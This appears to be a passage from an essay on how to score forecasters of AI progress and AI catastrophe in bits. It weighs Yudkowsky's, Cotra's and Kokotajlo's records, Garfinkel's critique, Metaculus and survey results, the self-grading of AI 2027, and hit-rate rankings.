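Cotra has since moved to much shorter timelines. By early 2025 she gave 25% to a milestone by 2028 and 50% by 2031 or 2032, roughly five times what her 2020 model implied for the same dates. The comparison is loose because the new milestone was weaker than transformative AI, and the old model estimated when training would become affordable, which could be years before anyone did it. Still, if such AI arrives by 2032, her 2025 forecast will have scored about two bits better than her 2020 one.

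Yudkowsky is harder to score. In a 2021 passage that Jotto999 quotes, he wrote that he had avoided turning his intuitions about timelines into probabilities, and conceded only that his behavior seemed to reveal a median "well before 2050". A commenter in the 2025 discussion used his later remarks and his bets on Manifold to estimate a median of 2029, with very wide error bars, and then asked whether Yudkowsky would like to hear this described as his doctrine of AGI in 2029.

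Nobody has won the two bits yet, and even forecasters with short timelines still haven't ruled out a long wait. In mid-2026 the team behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, updated its forecasts for an AI so good at programming that a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using it. One member gave 60% to this by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035, assuming that only technical difficulty slows progress, not government intervention. That leaves 20% for later, even though the milestone is well short of AGI.

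### Points not yet lost

In *How do you feel about LessWrong these days?*, a discussion thread from after GPT-4's release, Habryka argued that people who predict an AI catastrophe haven't been losing points every year it doesn't happen. He expected AI "to look great, until it explodes", just as the cryptocurrency exchange FTX looked great before it collapsed. His model and his critics' models probably made the same short-term predictions, so both sides got equal Bayes points.

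The formulas show when this works. Suppose a pessimist in 2020 gave a 2% chance to an AI catastrophe by 2026, and an optimist gave it practically none. Survival costs the pessimist log₂(0.98), or 0.03 bits, even if the pessimist considers catastrophe by 2060 nearly certain. Had the pessimist said 30% by 2026, the cost would be half a bit. Habryka said he had never had timelines on which people would probably be dead by then, and if so, the defense is good for him. It won't cover everyone forever. Yudkowsky has bet on Manifold, at prices up to 40%, that AI will wipe out humanity by 2030. If 40% is his real probability and humanity is still here afterwards, he'll lose about 0.7 bits to someone who said 1%. (The price may be a poor guide to what he believes, since nobody could collect on a win.)

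Alex Turner, an alignment researcher arguing against Habryka in the thread, disputed the premise that both sides had expected the same present. In his view, a theory of AI risk earns or loses points on everything it implies, and the usual arguments for catastrophe have implications for current systems. For example, if specifying what humans want is laborious and fragile, then getting GPT-4 to help people should have been very hard, and it wasn't. Turner also recalled predicting to Habryka in person that steering vectors would work. This technique changes a model's behavior by adding a fixed direction to its internal activity. According to Turner, Habryka had expected it to fail. If Turner's memory is right, Habryka lost a point on a prediction unrelated to survival.

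Whether pessimists lost points over GPT-4 depends on what they had on record. Another researcher in the thread said that in 2019 it had seemed plausible that getting GPT-4's level of good behavior would take much more elaborate methods, and was surprised that simple training on human feedback was enough. Somebody countered with a warning from an older paper by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, that a machine smart enough to understand its designers' intentions "would not necessarily act as intended". On that version of the theory, a chatbot that understands requests is no surprise. But GPT-4 also mostly acts on them. A pessimist who gave that a 50% chance in advance would be 0.85 bits behind an optimist who gave it 90%, while a pessimist who also gave it 90% would be level with the optimist.

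One commenter thought current systems shouldn't count either way, because the classic worries are about what happens after AGI, and a theory of good moves in Go is no worse for not covering chess. That is fair if the theory behind those worries really doesn't cover current systems, but not if someone uses it to explain each new chatbot failure and then declares it irrelevant to the successes.

If nothing before the catastrophe could count against a view, it can't be tested in time to be useful. Habryka's view wasn't quite like that, since he agreed that being alive in 20 to 30 years would count against him. Another defender of the same kind of view admitted feeling defensive about it. This person said that if the danger does stay hidden until late, pessimists who are asked for near-term bets are set up to lose them, and look bad if they refuse. That could be true, but listeners would still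 have no results on which to award points.

Under the same rule, pessimists gain no points when the present looks the way everyone expected. Christiano made this point to Yudkowsky in November 2021, at the start of a five-year period that ended last month. He wrote that if they turned out to agree about the near future, Yudkowsky shouldn't say at the end of those five years, "and see how much the world looked like I said?"

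## Does informal scorekeeping measure foresight?

Christiano was asking Yudkowsky to rule out in advance a move that Jotto999 thinks is common in discussions of AI. Jotto999, who has forecast on more than a thousand Metaculus questions, compares it to a financial pundit who keeps warning of a recession but adds that nobody can predict when recessions come. Every time the market falls, the pundit reminds people of the warnings. Because the warnings have no deadline, they can't be proved false, so the pundit can gain credit from them but not lose it.

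Jotto999 sets four conditions for anyone who wants credit as a forecaster. They have to record the forecast beforehand, word it so that people will agree on whether the event happened, give a probability, and do this often enough to rule out a fluke or selective quotation. The Olympiad bet meets the first three conditions. Most other claims of credit for predicting AI progress don't meet all three.

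### A "successful advance prediction"

Jotto999's main example is from the spring of 2022, when the median forecast date on a Metaculus question about a weak form of AGI became about five years earlier. Yudkowsky tweeted about watching other people update in "excruciatingly predictable directions", and wondered whether Metaculus would look saner if its users predicted what the site's forecast would be in three years. A month later DeepMind released Gato, a single system that handled both language and games, and the median jumped again. Yudkowsky said he hadn't updated, but he gave no forecast of his own to compare with the site's.

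After Jotto999 criticized the tweets, Yudkowsky replied that his question about the next three years had implied that the median would move again, and claimed this as "a successful advance prediction, if something of a meta one". Eli Tyre, another LessWrong user, answered that if the median hadn't moved, Yudkowsky could have said he was only asking a question. More likely, everyone would have forgotten the tweet. A remark shouldn't earn many points if it would have lost none by turning out wrong.

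The prediction was also very easy. At some point in the next three years, the commenter artifex expected the median on Metaculus's general-AI question to move five years earlier with 80% probability, and five years later with 85% probability. Both happened. The median was June 2036 in July 2022, July 2043 two months later, and March 2038 when artifex checked again. Even if Yudkowsky had been certain that the median would move earlier, he would have gained only log₂(100/80), or 0.3 bits, over someone who said 80%. A forecast of the median on a particular day three years later would have been a better test, because swings in opposite directions would cancel out.

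The jump after Gato wasn't obviously foolish, either. David Johnston, one of the forecasters, explained that the question required a single system to do both the language tasks and the game playing. He had doubted that anyone would bother to combine them, even once they could. After Gato he no longer doubted it, and he moved his forecast from 2034 to 2026. That update wasn't necessarily a mistake, even if Gato showed nothing new about how capable AI was becoming.

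Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the writing of *AI 2027*, thought Jotto999 was being unfair because Yudkowsky had implied that he understood AI better than the people on Metaculus but hadn't claimed a great forecasting record. Kokotajlo said he would make the same kind of claim, since he thought both that his AGI forecasts were better than the typical Metaculus forecast and that he had barely any track record. Jotto999 partly agreed and changed "claimed" to "implied" in the essay, but pointed out that Yudkowsky had told Christiano how to "start producing a track record like this", which suggests that Yudkowsky thought he had one.

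Kokotajlo's distinction is real, since people can have good judgment they've never demonstrated. But the distinction doesn't help a listener decide how much to trust them, and Kokotajlo himself thought it reasonable for outsiders to defer to Metaculus over him or Yudkowsky.

### Who decides what came true?

When a prediction has no agreed test, the people judging it usually already have an opinion of the forecaster. Jotto999 noted that Yudkowsky can point to any impressive AI result as a success for his side of the debate with Hanson. Only people who agree that the predicted thing has happened will raise their opinion of him. Jotto999 disagreed with Hanson on more points than with Yudkowsky, but would still have marked the debate "ambiguous". Zack Davis, who had supplied the clearest example of a miss by Hanson, made a similar point against his own example. He said that explaining afterwards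 why events were less surprising on your view isn't much harder than rationalizing the view in the first place.

Selective memory makes this worse. One commenter recalled Yudkowsky saying at a party in March 2005 that an AI beating Go champions would be a sign of real progress toward AGI, and counted it as a successful prediction. It may have been one, but nobody wrote it down at the time, and after AlphaGo people are much more likely to remember a remark about Go than one about a milestone that turned out not to matter.

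People can also choose which results to mention. An admirer in the thread mentioned that Yudkowsky bought stocks on March 23, 2020, the day the market hit its low for the year. Someone else found a public registry of bets that listed two losses for him and no wins. Neither is much evidence. In one of the lost bets, he stood to win 20 times his stake, so it was worth taking if he thought he had more than about a 5% chance. He would usually lose bets like that even if his probabilities were perfect.

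### Can every belief become a number?

Yudkowsky said he didn't give dates because he feared his probabilities would be stupider than his intuitions. Adam Shimi developed this into a more general defense. A forecasting site accepts only certain kinds of probability distribution, and someone's beliefs might support qualitative conclusions without determining a single distribution. Entering one anyway would be like choosing one of an equation's many solutions and calling it "the" solution.

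Jotto999 answered that people who are very uncertain should give a wider distribution. That doesn't fully answer the objection, because a wide distribution is still a specific distribution. But a person in Shimi's position can state a bound, which can also earn credit. For example, Yudkowsky's median of "well before 2050" means that he gave AGI by 2050 a probability of at least 50%. Against someone who gave it 30%, he gains at least log₂(50/30), or about 0.7 bits, if AGI arrives by then, and loses at least log₂(70/50), or about 0.5 bits, if it doesn't.

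Using several tests to judge a prediction is a similar partial fix for ambiguous wording. Donald Hobson imagined somebody in 1970 predicting that more future progress would be in computers than in rockets. That person would have been clearly right, but any single test could fail to capture what they meant. Jotto999 suggested a basket of tests, such as each industry's share of the economy, the number of people who own a computer or have flown in a rocket, and the change in the cost of computing compared with the cost of putting a kilogram into space. Somebody who does well on most of these tests has earned the credit, even if one or two were badly chosen.

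MondSemmel argued that no scoring rule is needed because real-world results already serve as the score, and thought Yudkowsky had earned his "bajillion Bayes points" by founding the LessWrong community and being decades ahead on the risk from AI. To MondSemmel, looking only at formal forecasts seemed to ignore everything else a person does. Jotto999 agreed that the achievements were outstanding but didn't think they predicted forecasting accuracy nearly as well as making some forecasts and checking the results. Another commenter added that success can lead to more success regardless of the quality of the judgment behind it, which weakens the argument that a long run of success can't be luck.

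Yudkowsky deserves some credit for being decades early, especially on whether AGI would matter at all. But calling him "ahead" partly means that other people came to agree with him, and the Metaculus prediction also gives him credit because opinions moved toward his. Such a shift carries some information about who was right when real events, such as GPT-3, cause it, but opinions can also move because he is persuasive.

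### Garfinkel's list

Garfinkel's essay, *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, came out a month after Jotto999's and lists six examples against Yudkowsky. Two are predictions that clearly failed. In 1999, when he was about twenty, Yudkowsky guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive no later than 2010 and thought it would probably wipe out humanity by default. In 2001, he expected his small team to build an AI that would surpass humans, probably around 2008 or 2010.

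The next three examples depend more on the reader's own views. Garfinkel thought Yudkowsky had been far too confident in the Hanson debate that AI would advance suddenly, in one place and without much computing power. He also thought Yudkowsky had treated early arguments for AI risk as nearly decisive despite their large gaps, and had put too much weight on an argument from the mathematics of rational choice. Garfinkel's sixth example is that Yudkowsky never seemed to acknowledge the other five.

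Garfinkel himself labeled the examples "cherry-picked". He later explained that he had formed his view of Yudkowsky's record while reading many old papers, blog posts and mailing lists to learn the field's history. He had wanted to present each example as the main belief behind a stage of Yudkowsky's career, and used the ones that came to mind first. Then he realized he couldn't show that they were the main ones, and that more reflection would probably turn up better predictions too.

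The rule he gave up would have made the list much stronger evidence, because it selects beliefs by their importance and not by how they turned out. Without such a rule, suppose a critic searches twenty-five years of someone's writing for six bad predictions. If a good forecaster and a bad one would each have made at least six, the critic will find them either way, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the list gives zero bits of evidence about which one the person is. The list can still refute the idea that someone is nearly always right, and Garfinkel defended it on similar grounds. He thought cherry-picking was normally bad but fair against someone who is already very highly respected and often draws attention to his own successes.

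One reply was that an essay on nanotechnology by a twenty-year-old is no more revealing than anyone else's dumb high-school essay. Garfinkel didn't accept the comparison, because few people that age conclude that a technology is about to kill everyone and then found an organization to deal with it. He also thought the nanotechnology prediction was strikingly similar to the one Yudkowsky was making about AI in 2022.

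Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, objected to the method. In his view, people without a mixed record mostly don't have one because they never made any big claims, and a mixed record is "the price of entry" for breaking new ground. He agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident. If Yudkowsky's probabilities on his biggest claims were twice as high as they should be, Ngo wrote, that would be "a huge hit in terms of Bayes points", but he thought it mattered less than whether Yudkowsky had noticed the right considerations. The hit is easy to calculate. Someone who says 90% about things that happen 45% of the time falls behind someone who says 45% by an average of

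0.45 × log₂(45/90) + 0.55 × log₂(55/10) = 0.9 bits

per claim, taking the second forecaster's lead as positive.

Garfinkel replied that Ngo was answering a different question. Yudkowsky could be an unusually original thinker without his probabilities deserving unusual weight. By 2022, people in the field mostly agreed that AI risk was worth taking seriously and wanted to know whether it was nearer 5% or 99%. Garfinkel seems right on that narrower question, though his six examples can't show how large a correction to make.

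### Forecasts scored in full

Metaculus publishes results for all its resolved questions on a subject. *Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record*, an early analysis of its AI questions, reports a Brier score of 0.207 for the community's forecasts on yes-or-no questions. A Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counting yes as 1 and no as 0, so lower is better and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The community did a little better than guessing, about as well as a perfectly calibrated forecaster who gave the likelier outcome a 71% chance on every question.

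In a later test, AI Digest, a site that explains AI developments, had 421 people answer the same questions about what would happen by the end of 2025. It recruited them mostly through X and its newsletter. They weren't typical of the public, since half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030. Epoch AI analyzed the results together with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*.

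| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research (human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contests | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
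| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The median forecasts were close on most of the benchmarks and 20 points too low on Cybench. Some people had assumed that AI companies wouldn't want to report high hacking scores. The forecasters did worse at predicting effects outside the lab, and underestimated revenue by nearly half even though they were more bullish about AI than almost anyone.

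A median that lands near the result doesn't reveal how much probability people gave to that result, but the survey also asked for some probabilities. The median forecaster gave 60%, 30% and 65% to OpenAI raising its risk ratings for cybersecurity, for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and for models acting autonomously. All three went up. Treated as one person's independent forecasts, these score −3.1 bits, slightly worse than the −3.0 for saying 50% each time. Three questions are far too few to judge anybody by, but people looking back would probably remember the two that the median got right. (A fourth question, on persuasion, had no answer because OpenAI dropped the category.)

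Ajeya Cotra came third out of the 421 people in the scored survey, although she had been losing points in informal arguments for her old 2050 median. People who expected human-level AI by 2030 did about as well overall as people who expected it later, which limits what a year of benchmark scores can show about AGI timelines. Jotto999 thought short-term questions were still worth scoring, because forecasters who are badly calibrated over three years are unlikely to do better over thirty.

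### Scoring a story

*AI 2027* is a narrative, which makes it harder to score, but it contains enough numbers for the AI Futures Project to have graded its own forecast. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that progress on the quantitative measures was about 65% of the predicted pace, and judges most of the qualitative predictions to be on pace. *AI 2027* predicted that the SWE-bench score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.

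The 65% depends on how the graders combined the results. They averaged by category so that the seven predictions about computing power, out of fifteen in total, wouldn't dominate. Averaging the predictions one by one gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The graders deserve credit for choosing the least flattering of these methods, but people could choose among the figures to support either a critical or a favorable view. The choice of forecast to compare against also matters. The length of coding task that AI could handle was growing at 1.04 times the pace of their model's central path, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the graph they had originally published, which contained an error.

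The qualitative grades leave even more room for judgment. The scenario has the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, and the authors estimated the real lead at zero to two months. One reader asked which company was supposed to be leading, since different companies were ahead in different areas, and thought a prediction that developers would update models "frequently" deserved about a B, because nobody had specified how often. The authors noted that one long passage, about training models to follow a written specification, was already true when they published it, so it earns no points for foresight.

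In FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026), a forecaster who had contributed to the scenario's timelines found many parallels with real events but said it was hard to evaluate a story for accuracy. In one parallel, the story has people sympathetic to AI safety lose their positions inside the leading company, while the US government actually tried to blacklist a whole company, Anthropic, after it refused some of the Pentagon's terms. Whether that counts as a hit depends on how closely the reader expects events to match the story. The people who wrote the scenario also changed their minds about its pace. Their median dates for a superhuman AI programmer moved later during 2025, and in early 2026 two of them moved theirs about a year and a half earlier.

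Kokotajlo's earlier scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like", covers a longer period. He wrote it in August 2021, before ChatGPT. The journalist Clara Collier went through it with him five years later and called the predictions "frighteningly accurate" in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (Collier, 2026). He had predicted a boom in chatbots, training runs costing over $100 million, a shift from making models bigger to letting them work for longer before answering, and the arrival of AI assistants in 2026. Kokotajlo thought he had been somewhat lucky with the exact years.

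He also got several things wrong. He expected the chip shortage to ease in 2024, but it got worse. He thought AI agents would come from training language models on games such as Diplomacy, but companies mostly trained them on mathematics, coding and web research. He predicted so much AI propaganda that political groups would retreat to separate versions of the internet. He first told Collier that his propaganda prediction was basically wrong, but later said the effect might be as large as he had predicted without anyone noticing. He thought his forecasts about chip factories were too vague to judge properly.

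Suppose a story makes twenty independent predictions, its author gives each one 80%, and sixteen come true. That's the number the author should have expected, although the chance of the whole story coming true was only about 1%. If a typical reader at the time would have given each prediction 40%, the author gains

16 × log₂(80/40) + 4 × log₂(20/60) = 9.7 bits

over the reader. If the reader would have said 75%, the same sixteen hits and four misses are worth 0.2 bits. Collier recalled that few people were predicting such things in 2021, so Kokotajlo probably deserves something closer to the first figure. But nobody recorded those readers' probabilities, and Kokotajlo didn't attach any to most of his own predictions. Asked how far his record should move people toward believing *AI 2027*, he said "certainly not zero, but not infinite either".

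### Ranking people by hit rate

Collecting everything a pundit has said is one way to stop people choosing their favorite examples. The Prediction Archive, a public database, uses AI to find and grade tens of thousands of predictions going back decades. In September 2026, the economist Alex Tabarrok was surprised to learn that it ranked him first in the world. Tabarrok (2026) writes in *The Prediction Archive* that the ranking uses a Wilson score, a hit rate adjusted for the number of predictions. Bryan Caplan, another economist, had been more accurate but had made fewer predictions.

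A common version of the Wilson score takes the low end of the plausible range for a forecaster's true hit rate. Nine hits out of ten gives about 60%, while 85 out of 100 gives about 77%, so the forecaster with 85 hits ranks higher despite a lower raw rate. This helps guard against flukes, but it ignores how hard the predictions were.

Suppose a pundit predicts a hundred events that everybody considers 95% likely. About 95 of them happen, and the pundit gets a Wilson score of about 89%. The credit over everyone else is log₂(95/95) for each hit and log₂(5/5) for each miss, which comes to zero bits. A second pundit picks a hundred long shots that everyone else puts at 10%, gives each of them 30%, and is right about the odds, so thirty happen. That earns

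30 × log₂(30/10) + 70 × log₂(70/90) = 22 bits.

If the archive counts each of those as a prediction that the event will happen, the second pundit has a hit rate of 30% and ranks far below the first. Tabarrok advised treating the numbers with some skepticism, because some of what the AI had marked as predictions seemed to be remarks about current events.
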